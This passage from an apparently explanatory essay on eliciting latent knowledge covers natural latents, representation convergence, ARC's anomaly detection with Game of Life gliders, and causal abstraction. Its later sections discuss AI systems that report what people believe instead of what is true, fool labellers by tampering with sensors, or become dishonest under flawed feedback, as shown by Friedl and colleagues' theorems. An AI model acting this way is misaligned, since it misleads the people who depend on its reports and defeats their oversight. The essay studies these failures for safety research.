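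When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average number of bits we still need to specify Λ′ when we know Λ. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the greatest uncertainty that remains about Λ′ when we know only one of the parts.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so ε_med is zero. We can also tell Λ′ from the second batch, unless the coin is nearly fair. Nearly fair coins make up about 6% of the possibilities and leave about one bit of uncertainty, so ε_red should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives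 0.058. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

To apply this to translation, they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂ in its own model. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

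The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob may use the raw data X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and anything else, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an earlier explanation of the same research, applies the result to neural networks. Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large, messy network. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, and they may encode other things too. If the researcher can also estimate the activations from either set of numbers alone, the activations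 encode little besides the bias.

Such activations should exist in any network that reads the first half of the data, stores a summary in memory, and predicts the second half correctly from that memory. Any information in the first half that is relevant to the second has to pass through the memory, so the memory mediates between the two halves.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. And if Bob's latent is the raw data, "translating" it means computing Alice's concept from scratch. Even if "diamond" is guaranteed to be some function of a predictor's memory, that function may be extremely complicated, which is the worst case in the ELK report.

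### Summaries that are not true factors

Neither condition refers to the process that generated the data. The coin's bias is part of that process, so it is a true factor. The side that came up more often is not a true factor, because we work it out afterwards by counting.

Temperature is a more important example. In a simple model of a gas, the true factors are the positions and velocities of the molecules, and temperature isn't one of them. But at equilibrium we can estimate the temperature precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. The velocity of a single molecule is a true factor, but we cannot recover it from a distant chunk. A network could recover every factor and leave us to calculate the temperature, or it could keep the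 temperature in a single variable and have no record of individual molecules.

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* gives a reason to expect other minds to use such summaries. As molecules collide, their large-scale behaviour comes to depend on ever smaller differences in their starting positions. Nobody can measure differences that small, so even a superintelligence soon can't predict much beyond conserved quantities such as energy. Most functions are just as sensitive to missing information. If we choose a function of a million bits at random, knowing all but 50 of the bits gives us almost no information about its output. The functions worth tracking are the few whose outputs we can still predict when some of the inputs are unknown.

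But a conserved quantity need not be a natural latent, as a commenter on the same essay showed. In the commenter's example, the "laws of physics" turn over a random but always even number of coins in a row of fair coins at each step, so whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes. If we see every coin except one, we can't tell whether the number of heads is odd or even, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails too, because once we know that the number is even, the visible coins determine the hidden one. An agent could have good reason to track this quantity even though the theorem would not apply to it.

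### The cost of noise

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes a case where Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a new random bit replaces the copy. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. But all four combinations of bits are now possible, so if Alice's answer depends on her bit, she will sometimes disagree with Bob. The only value they can both compute and always agree on is a constant.

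*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that the approximate version has limits too. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long series of flips of the same coin, and the two series are equally long. Adding Bob's flips to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias. Longer series make the estimate better, but they don't change this half-bit gain.

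We can reduce this error by using a vaguer latent, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, but then the latent no longer explains everything the two series share. The essay calculates the best compromise for two views related by a Gaussian distribution. Even with that compromise, the larger of the two errors is at least about a fifth of a bit when the views are almost identical.

This loss matters little for rich concepts. A series of 500 flips gives just under 4 bits of information about the bias, and only half a bit is missing. But the loss could be a serious problem for rare events. If thieves take the diamond on 1% of nights, whether it is gone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A variable in the predictor that contained no information about theft would therefore satisfy a guarantee with the coin example's error of 0.12 bits.

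The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, from the same research programme, gives an example in which near agreement is not enough. A million random bits go into a channel. Alice is almost certain that the same million bits come out, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, so it would take only about 50 bits of evidence to convert one to the other's view. Yet Alice has a natural latent containing a million bits, while Bob's is empty.

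Several commenters on the post reply that Alice and Bob disagree about something fundamental and ought to have different concepts, and they doubt that people and AIs trained on similar data would differ in this way. A later addition to the post gives a bound for one way of constructing natural latents, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. Wentworth and Lorell say that another version of the theory, based on the lengths of computer programs, does tolerate approximate agreement. They also announced a proof that would have extended the 2025 theorem to latents that the data do not fully determine, but it had a fatal flaw. By July 2026 the question was settled only for the Gaussian case.

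### Does ELK already assume a shared concept?

Some people argue that ELK would make no sense unless people and the predictor had some concepts in common. ARC sets demanding working criteria for saying that the predictor "knows" about the diamond. The diamond's location must matter to the predictor's training objective and have observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the predictor's computation must also reliably track the location and improve the predictor's forecasts.

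According to this argument, "diamond" must be a useful abstraction for both the human and the predictor, however alien the rest of the predictor may be. Otherwise, there would be no natural way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator, and nobody could solve ELK without already knowing everything the predictor knows.

A concept may be useful to a person and an AI for different reasons. Two variables that track the same diamond should have a lot in common, but the systems that use them may not. For example, we could follow a footballer's movements with a GPS tag or by reading the news. The tag is useful because people move continuously, so the player's last position narrows down the next one. The news is useful because it contains facts about tournaments and the player's private life. A system built around one might have little in common with a system built around the other, even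 if both gave the right city.

ARC's criteria also describe which failures count against a proposed solution, and are not a prediction that real AI systems will meet those criteria. A feature that reliably tracks the diamond may still be a complicated function of many variables, so the overlap that ELK assumes is weaker than a shared natural latent.

The theorem could even favour the wrong concept. Suppose the two parts are the footage from two cameras, and a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. The footage from either camera shows whether a diamond appears to be on the pedestal, but not whether it is real. The appearance of a diamond therefore comes closer to being a natural latent than the presence of a real one. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warned that careless use of the idea could lead to familiar problems of deception and of agents tampering with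 their own inputs.

The choice of parts could also help. Suppose the owner scratches the stone on Monday and tests how well it conducts heat on Tuesday. If both tests are reliable and nobody touches the stone in between, we can tell from either result whether the stone is real. Any variable in the predictor that mediates between the two results must then encode whether the stone is real. Like Nayebi's result about the scratch test, this guarantee depends on tests that can expose the fake.

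### Do trained models converge?

The theorem gives conditions for translation, but whether real minds meet them is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

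To test whether different models arrive at the same concepts, researchers can give a set of photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the vision model places nearest to it, then do the same for its caption with the language model. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between the two lists grows as the models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

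Much of the apparent agreement may come from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that some similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks, and rise as the networks get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions paired with the pictures and measured how much similarity remained.

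After this correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can hide a real trend. The score that the best-matching layers reach by chance depends on the models' internal dimensions, so correcting for it can penalize some models more than others. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend stayed positive. They conclude that convergence on overall geometry is still an open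 question.

They also re-examined two other studies from 2026. *Back into Plato's Cave* had found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of images. But the ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a set of 1,000 and the closest 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed roughly stable.

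The other study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and found that these networks also converge. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeated the local result rather than showing agreement on a larger scale.

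Even perfect agreement would not rule out a rotation, since these measures depend only on distances and angles between items. One robot could still store the cup's and knife's positions separately while another stores the mixtures a and b. These measures also don't test whether any particular variable mediates between parts of the world or can be recovered from each part.

Today's models may agree because they all learn mostly from photographs, text and code that people made. An AI trained on very different sensors might not converge with them. Most tests also use static images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), there has been little work on models that predict the effects of actions, the kind that would run a SmartVault. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers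 may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality.

Evidence about people is more indirect. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. It tests whether the factors thought to drive convergence, such as a model's size and competence, also make language models match human brain activity more closely. But even a close match with brain activity wouldn't show that a model's concept of a diamond excludes the same good fakes as a person's does.

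### Concepts that people care about

Even if different minds share many natural latents, these may not be the concepts people want to ask about. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which we can tell from any small patch of a photograph. No patch tells us who owns the bicycle, though ownership may be the only thing in dispute between its owner and a thief. A commenter on the 2025 paper says more generally that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not determine.

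Another commenter, on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, has the opposite worry, that there will be too many latents. Real agents probably have an enormous number, at many levels of detail, and for communication or alignment we would want to ignore nearly all of them. The two conditions don't favour the ones that matter to us, so something else has to bring in people's interests, perhaps the choice of which parts of the world to compare.

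The theory doesn't yet cover most ordinary words either. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and predicts that concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will be more complicated structures built from several latents, each natural under different conditions. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, Wentworth replied that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was probably deeply confused. He planned to work out the underlying theory of agents first.

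## Whether human concepts are among the true factors or built from them

If "diamond" is one of the recovered variables, as the hopeful view holds, a few labels are enough to pick it out. A more cautious view is that it is a function of many variables, so someone still has to find the function. The Game of Life is a good test case because we know all its true factors and can check whether a familiar concept is among them.

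### Gliders in a world made of cells

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears four steps later, shifted one square right and one square down.

A glider is a pattern of several cells, and any single cell is little help in finding one. A glider moving in this direction goes through four shapes, and its three-by-three box fits in 98² = 9,604 places in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. "There is such a glider in the grid" therefore means that at least one of 4 × 9,604 = 38,416 conditions holds, each specifying the states of nine cells.

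ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a thought experiment about scientists who know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, each of which fires when the cell under it is alive. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from one to the other. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, which is 100 times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it is made of.

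The scientists then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the trained model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the true rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what happens at A and B. Its variables are then exactly the true factors, but the scientists still don't know where in the model to look for a glider. (No recovery theorem of the kind described earlier would guarantee that the model's variables match the true factors. The two sensors supply 2,000 bits, and even a 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 cells, so the readings cannot determine the state.)

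ARC proposed looking for the reason the model produces the pattern so often. The crudest explanation treats all cells as independent. Under this assumption, the share of live cells falls from 10% at the start to about 5% after one step and 0.75% after two. A and B are also independent, so this explanation predicts only the 0.0001%.

A better explanation has to include a glider that passes through A and then B. A glider has five live cells, and five given cells are all alive at the start with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. It can have four possible shapes, so the chance that one starts at a given place is about 0.004%, if we ignore the cells that have to be dead. The cells in its path are probably empty, and if they are, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. The pattern should therefore occur on about 0.004% of steps, which is 40 times the independent rate but less than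 half the observed rate.

The scientists can use this chain of events as a detector. When the pattern occurs in a new run, they check whether the five cells of a glider appeared and whether anything got in the way. A computer could do this without anyone understanding what a glider is. The concept is not a variable in the model, and nobody has labelled any gliders. The scientists supplied only a regularity in their own observations.

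ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same idea to the vault, where the regularity is that a diamond keeps appearing, unchanged, on several cameras. A simple predictor might model the diamond as one of several basic, stable objects. A more complex one might simulate photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The regularity would have a different explanation in each predictor, but the same procedure would find both explanations, so it wouldn't matter whether "diamond" was a basic variable or built from many variables. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but no longer because the atoms stayed where they were. Since the usual explanation doesn't apply, the owner should get a warning.

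### Look-alikes and glider guns

Other things can also set off both sensors. For example, an acorn, a small pattern that grows into a large and messy one, might occasionally do so with the right delay. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between A and B, and acorns for the other 0.01%. The scientists could require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation, then check whether any explanation that meets this standard fails to cover the new case. If an acorn set off the sensors in the new case, an explanation that includes only gliders fails to cover it but still meets the standard, so the scientists flag the case as possibly not a glider.

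This test flags everything unless the scientists restrict what counts as an explanation. Every run has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from the sensors. The scientists could split the explanation into gliders that appear with that feature and gliders that appear without it. If they drop the first part, the remaining explanation covers almost all of the correlation, but not the new case. ARC hoped to prevent this with a rule that an explanation still covers a case if its reasoning never uses the rare feature. But ARC had no definition of "explanation" precise enough to show that this rule would work.

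Glider guns, which are patterns that send out one glider after another, cause the opposite problem. Their gliders are genuine, but the explanation includes the claim that gliders form by chance at the start, which is false of these, so the scientists would flag them too. Examples of glider guns would fix this, but the scientists may not have any, because guns might occur only in worlds with complex AI systems. Those systems could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people doing the labelling. ARC accepts that a detector of anything unusual could be useful but would not solve ELK. A critic who had worked on the method expected false alarms in the vault whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill.

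To avoid this, the scientists need to pick out the glider without its history. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. The gun is also a common cause, but an earlier one. In a new case, the scientists would look for explanations that cover the usual correlation and, separately, why A fired and why B fired. If one glider passed through both sensors, these explanations should together account for the whole pattern, wherever the glider came from. The explanations may not do so if two different gliders hit A and B. But it isn't clear what a correlation in a single case means, and ARC was not sure that the proposal would work.

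Even if it did, the method would draw the boundary of a concept where some people would not. Suppose a glider hits debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers by hitting more debris. ARC expects the method to classify this as probably not a glider, unless such accidents are common in the training data. The method would also not count an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry as a strawberry, because a copying machine caused its colour, seeds and flavour to occur together.

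ARC at first thought this was a bug, then decided it was right. By the same reasoning, an AI asked to move someone would not be allowed to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination. One reader replied that this would be acceptable, since a person is their information. The two sides can disagree about whether the person has arrived even if they agree about the position of every atom.

By 2026 the method was no longer a priority. In an account of the agenda, one ARC researcher lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without sampling its output. For one simple type of network with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling.

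Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, still believes that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of the causes of regularities. But he writes in *Returning to ARC* that the team has not spent much time on this recently, because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone at ARC is more optimistic and reports that ARC has much clearer answers to most of the open questions than it did in 2025.

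### One process at several levels

The Game of Life also raises doubts about the phrase "the true factors". Cells produce the sensor readings, but in a sense gliders do too. If a glider passes through A and the space beyond is empty, we can predict when B will fire without simulating any cells, by moving the glider one square diagonally every four steps.

Researchers call this relation causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines it using a map from low-level variables to high-level ones and a matching between interventions at the two levels, such that matched interventions have results that agree. For example, we could move a glider ten squares to the left by changing cells, run the cells for four steps and read off its new horizontal position. Or we could take its old horizontal position, subtract ten for the move and add one for the four steps. In empty space,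 both methods give the same answer.

When debris is in the way, the simple rule may predict that the glider continues when it has in fact broken up. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as an error to measure. Abstraction is then a matter of degree, and "glider" is a better variable in an empty region than in a crowded one.

When we set a high-level variable, we also have to choose among the low-level states that fit it. For example, a glider at a given spot can have any of four shapes, and its shape may affect what happens when it hits debris. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) lets this choice depend on the variable's causes within the model and redraws any influences from outside the model at random.

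One process can therefore have more than one correct causal model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) studies processes in which low-level variables determine hidden factors, which in turn determine further low-level variables. We can get a causal model of either the low-level variables or the factors by leaving out the other set. The paper proves that the model of the factors is a valid abstraction of the low-level model, though the two share no variables.

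The recovery theorems avoid this issue by assuming a particular list of factors z from the start. Most of them also assume that the observations determine z, which excludes some levels of description. A camera that shows every cell rules out a list of only glider positions, because scenes with the same gliders and different debris look different. Two sensors that each measure one cell rule out a list of all the cells. The level at which recovery is possible therefore depends partly on the sensors, and also on which interventions the data contain.

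### Recovering blocks of variables

Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, study pairs of observations taken before and after an unknown intervention on the same scene. Earlier work had shown that a learner can recover every variable and the causal graph from such pairs if the interventions sometimes change each variable on its own. Li and colleagues allow interventions that always change several variables together.

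Their example has five unnamed variables. To make it concrete, let these be the temperature outside the vault, the brightness of the street lights, how far the vault door is open, the diamond's position along a shelf, and the weight on a pressure plate. The door affects the diamond's position, and the diamond's position affects the weight. The data contain three kinds of intervention:

- Someone moves the diamond.
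- Someone moves the diamond and resets the weight.
- Someone resets the weight and opens or closes the door.

Variables that an intervention cannot affect, directly or indirectly, keep exactly the same values. Moving the diamond, with or without resetting the weight, cannot affect the temperature, the brightness or the door. The door affects the diamond, so when someone changes the door, only the temperature and the brightness are sure to stay the same.

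Li and colleagues prove that the learner can separate two variables if some kind of intervention leaves one of them unchanged and can alter the other. In the example this gives three blocks:

{temperature, brightness}, {diamond's position, weight}, {door}

Every model that fits the data contains these blocks and the causal arrows between them, but it may mix the variables inside a block. The door has its own block even though no intervention changed it alone. The proof relies on the unchanged variables, which confine each kind of pair to its own surface in the space of all possible pairs. A smooth, invertible mixing function preserves these surfaces, so the surfaces must match in any two models that fit the same data.

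A further theorem separates the diamond's position from the weight. The two kinds of intervention that move the diamond leave the same variables unchanged, and the diamond's position is the only target they share. Its new value is independent of everything before the intervention, which is enough to isolate the position if it is a single number. The theorem doesn't recover the position's causal relations with other individual variables. If every intervention that moved the diamond also reset the weight, the blocks would stay the same, but this theorem would no longer isolate the diamond's position.

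Li and colleagues argue that the recoverable abstraction is in some ways the "real" ground truth, because it is the simplest model consistent with the data. On that reading, the true factors depend on the experiment. If someone also reset the weight on its own, the diamond's position and the weight would become separate factors, even though the vault would be the same.

The paper does not discuss human concepts, but its result suggests one way in which data could favour them. People move whole diamonds, not individual atoms. If every intervention changes either all the atoms of a diamond or none of them, the atoms end up in the same block, and the learner has found, without any labels, something like an object. However, the block could mix the atoms' positions in any way, so we couldn't tell directly from the block whether they form a diamond. A piece of glass might also get a block of its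 own. The idea doesn't work for gliders, because a glider occupies different cells at different times.

The data requirements are also demanding. The learner needs pairs of observations that differ only because of an intervention, and the intervention must cut its targets off from their usual causes. Li and colleagues suggest that successive observations of a changing system could serve as pairs, but they tested learning only on a toy problem.

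### Carbon-14 and the mirror-imaged dog

Suppose we know all of physics and have chosen the right level of description. It may still be unclear what counts as a diamond. The definition from the first section, carbon atoms with bonds to four other carbon atoms, does not mention isotopes. The people who posed the diamond-maximizer problem ask what the program should do when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 has six protons, like all carbon, and forms the same bonds, but it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Two possible concepts are:

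- atoms with six protons
- atoms with six protons and six or seven neutrons

These two concepts agree on every diamond that anyone has mined. About 1% of the carbon atoms in a natural diamond have seven neutrons, but natural diamonds are so old that any carbon-14 they once contained has decayed. So we can't learn which concept a person means from labels on natural diamonds, however many we collect. The person may never have considered the question, and the answer could depend on what the diamond is for. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years, which matters to someone who wants the diamond to last a million years but probably not to someone buying a ring.

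The same people compare this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone we should care about a great deal. Even if we knew the size of every region of a chimpanzee's brain, and knew that it can plan and feel empathy but has no recursive language, we would still have to decide how much these things matter. When we redefine a familiar category in terms of its parts, we may decide such cases without noticing. One partial solution is to have the program identify the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, and ask its programmers about the rest.

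The same physical change can matter for one concept and not for another. Suppose an AI plans surgery that would turn a pet dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy. But many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would have no idea why. A mirror-imaged diamond, by contrast, is still a diamond. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond does no harm. Someone who knows all the physics can predict what each change does, but to tell which changes matter, they also need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

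### Can labels fix the boundary?

Some people who responded to the ELK report used such cases to argue against automated ontology identification. They define this as a procedure that takes a predictor and correct labels for a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, and must answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Requiring even one extra case is a strong demand, because we could then add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the procedure again. Combining reporters that never wrongly answer yes produces a reporter that never does so either. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only at a reporter that is right about every case. Labels from a few ordinary vaults would therefore be enough to answer every question about diamonds, however strange.

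The respondents find this implausible because people extend their concepts according to their goals. They describe a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted the categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. Labels about diamonds in vaults contain no information about such purposes, so it is unclear where the procedure could get that information.

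The procedure could stop before it reached such cases, but it would need a rule for where to stop. The rule would have to accept a rotated dog but not a mirror-imaged one, which again requires knowledge of what people value. The respondents had no formal proof that automated ontology identification is impossible. They also think people could still find their own concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

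Several readers objected to the repetition because repeating a procedure cannot create information, so any information missing from the labels must come from the assumption that a suitable predictor is always available. One reader considered this assumption far too strong. The respondents agreed that the repetition makes no sense and said this was why they doubted that such a procedure exists.

Another reader showed that endless improvement need not lead to a complete answer. Suppose a classifier can tell whether an essay of fewer than 100,000 characters is about astrology. We improve it by having it delete one space from the end of a longer essay and judge what is left. We can repeat this forever, and each round extends the classifier to slightly longer essays, but it never learns to handle a long essay that doesn't end in spaces.

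A realistic guarantee would also be less than certain. If each round is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 rounds are all safe is about 37%. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a procedure that extends a concept a little way with high confidence.

These objections weaken the formal argument, but they don't show how a reporter should handle the dog. Another reply is that a concept doesn't have to cover every case. If someone takes the diamond apart and reassembles it, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and an AI that looks only for plans with a clear yes will avoid that situation. Similarly, we can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding exactly which possible arrangements of molecules are people.

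This reply seems sufficient for most of the SmartVault owner's worries. A glass fake is clearly not a diamond, and in many situations the diamond is either definitely in the vault or definitely not, even though nobody watching the cameras could tell which.

It works less well for the dog. An owner who knows nothing about molecular handedness would call the mirror-imaged dog healthy without hesitation, so the case does not look ambiguous to her. The reporter could treat every mirror-imaged object as ambiguous, but it would then reject harmless plans for diamonds, and there may be other dangerous transformations that nobody has thought to list. It may be easier to ask a different question, such as whether the dog would be able to eat. A good predictor would probably represent the fact that the dog can't digest any food on Earth, and an honest reporter could reveal this to an owner who thought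 to ask.

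## Whether labels can pick the right variable where people cannot check

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as a diamond, and a network has recovered "the diamond is in the vault" as one of its variables, the owner still has to find that variable. The earlier estimate that 18 labels are enough to pick one factor out of 1,000 relies on each wrong variable disagreeing with about half the labels. But a wrong variable might agree with every correct label the owner can collect.

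### Four situations in the vault

There are at least three candidates for the variable: whether the diamond is present, whether the screen shows a diamond, and whether a careful person who studies the footage believes the diamond is there. The following table gives each candidate's value in four situations.

| Situation | Diamond present | Screen shows a diamond | Careful person believes it is there | Label |
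|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | No | No | No | No |
| Tampering that people spot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tampering that nobody can spot | No | Yes | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

One night of spotted tampering eliminates the screen variable, because the person writes "no" although the screen shows a diamond. But no number of correct labels can separate the diamond from the belief, because the two have the same value in every situation that people can label correctly. If someone labels a night of undetectable tampering, they will write "yes", which eliminates the diamond variable and keeps the belief.

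Different examples would not help. To choose between the diamond and the belief, the owner needs a case where the two differ. In any such case, the careful person is wrong about the diamond and so writes the wrong label.

The owner could open the vault the next morning and correct the labels. This would rule out the variable "what a person believes after watching the footage". But "what a person believes after opening the vault" would still match every label, and it would be wrong whenever a fake is good enough to pass inspection by hand.

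The belief is a rival only if the network has a variable for it, since otherwise a method that has to choose a single variable could not choose the belief. A model that predicts pictures of an empty room might have no such variable, but a model that predicts what people say and do probably needs something like it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence from language models. It compares two probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activations. One is a probe for truth, and the other separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so what people believed and what is true seem to be separate quantities in these models, though the truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

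### Training on feedback alone

Friedl and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in the table limits any training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. They represent the agent and its surroundings as a causal influence diagram. This is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and it includes the agent's decisions and the score that training rewards. In their main example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers can check and reward an answer about the temperature, but not one about sunshine, because the reward can depend only on what they observe.

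People may also be unable to interpret what they observe. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and lidar (laser distance) readings to a person, who has the same lidar readings as the AI but cannot work out an object's shape from them. Similarly, when tampering in the SmartVault is undetectable, the sensor data could still contain evidence of the theft in a form that no person can read.

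An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly call a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. But an agent's honest answers are all true if its observations determine the variable's value and it performs close enough to the best possible under every change to its environment. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's theorem and requires the same conditions. Given this result, developers might hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

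But an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then under the same conditions every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Suppose people label 100 nights, and the same camera trick fools them on three. A reporter that always gives the true answer agrees with 97 labels, while one that predicts the labels agrees with all 100. Rare random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because an agent that can't predict them does best by giving the true answer.

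Theorem 5.2, mentioned earlier, covers the case where every training label is correct. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of training code as correct or incorrect, but would miss some subtle bugs in other code. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict get the same score throughout training. If the training strategy does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict.

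The proof depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either agent. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't give the probability of getting an honest agent. Real training favours some solutions over others, and it might favour the honest one. The theorem also doesn't rule out rejecting or penalizing agents because of how they work internally, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

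They assume that the agent and the developers share all their variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch and is more than a recovery theorem could provide. The difficulty remains even then, so if recovering the factors helps with this problem, it must do so through something other than the labels.

### Choosing the variable furthest upstream

The causal graph might help. The diamond affects the footage, and the footage affects what a person believes. Suppose a network has recovered the arrows between the factors as well as the factors themselves, as von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem allows. The owner could then take all the variables that match every label and choose the one that comes earliest in the chain of causes, which would be the diamond rather than the belief. This rule is a reconstruction, and it does not appear in this form in ARC's work or in the papers that prove the recovery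 theorems.

The rule can pick a variable that is too far upstream. If every theft in the labelled data began with a broken door, "the door is intact" also agrees with every label, and the door is upstream of the diamond. But people can correct this mistake by breaking the door one night and leaving the diamond in place. Labelling that night "yes" then rules out the door variable. So the rule replaces a confusion that people cannot check with others that they usually can check.

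Each variable also needs a date, because a belief about the diamond can affect where the diamond is later. An owner who believes on Monday that the diamond is gone may call the police, who bring it back on Tuesday.

The conditions of the recovery theorem are harder to meet. Someone would have to intervene on the person's belief as well as on the diamond. The theorem also requires that the observations determine whether the diamond is there, and they do not if a fake affects every sensor exactly as the real diamond does. The rule could therefore help only with tampering that the sensors register but people cannot interpret.

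Christiano and colleagues considered a proposal that sounds similar but relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. A predictor that simulates the night's events in sequence computes the final footage last. They suggested charging the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, as well as for its own computation. (Without the second charge, the cheapest reporter would read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's work.)

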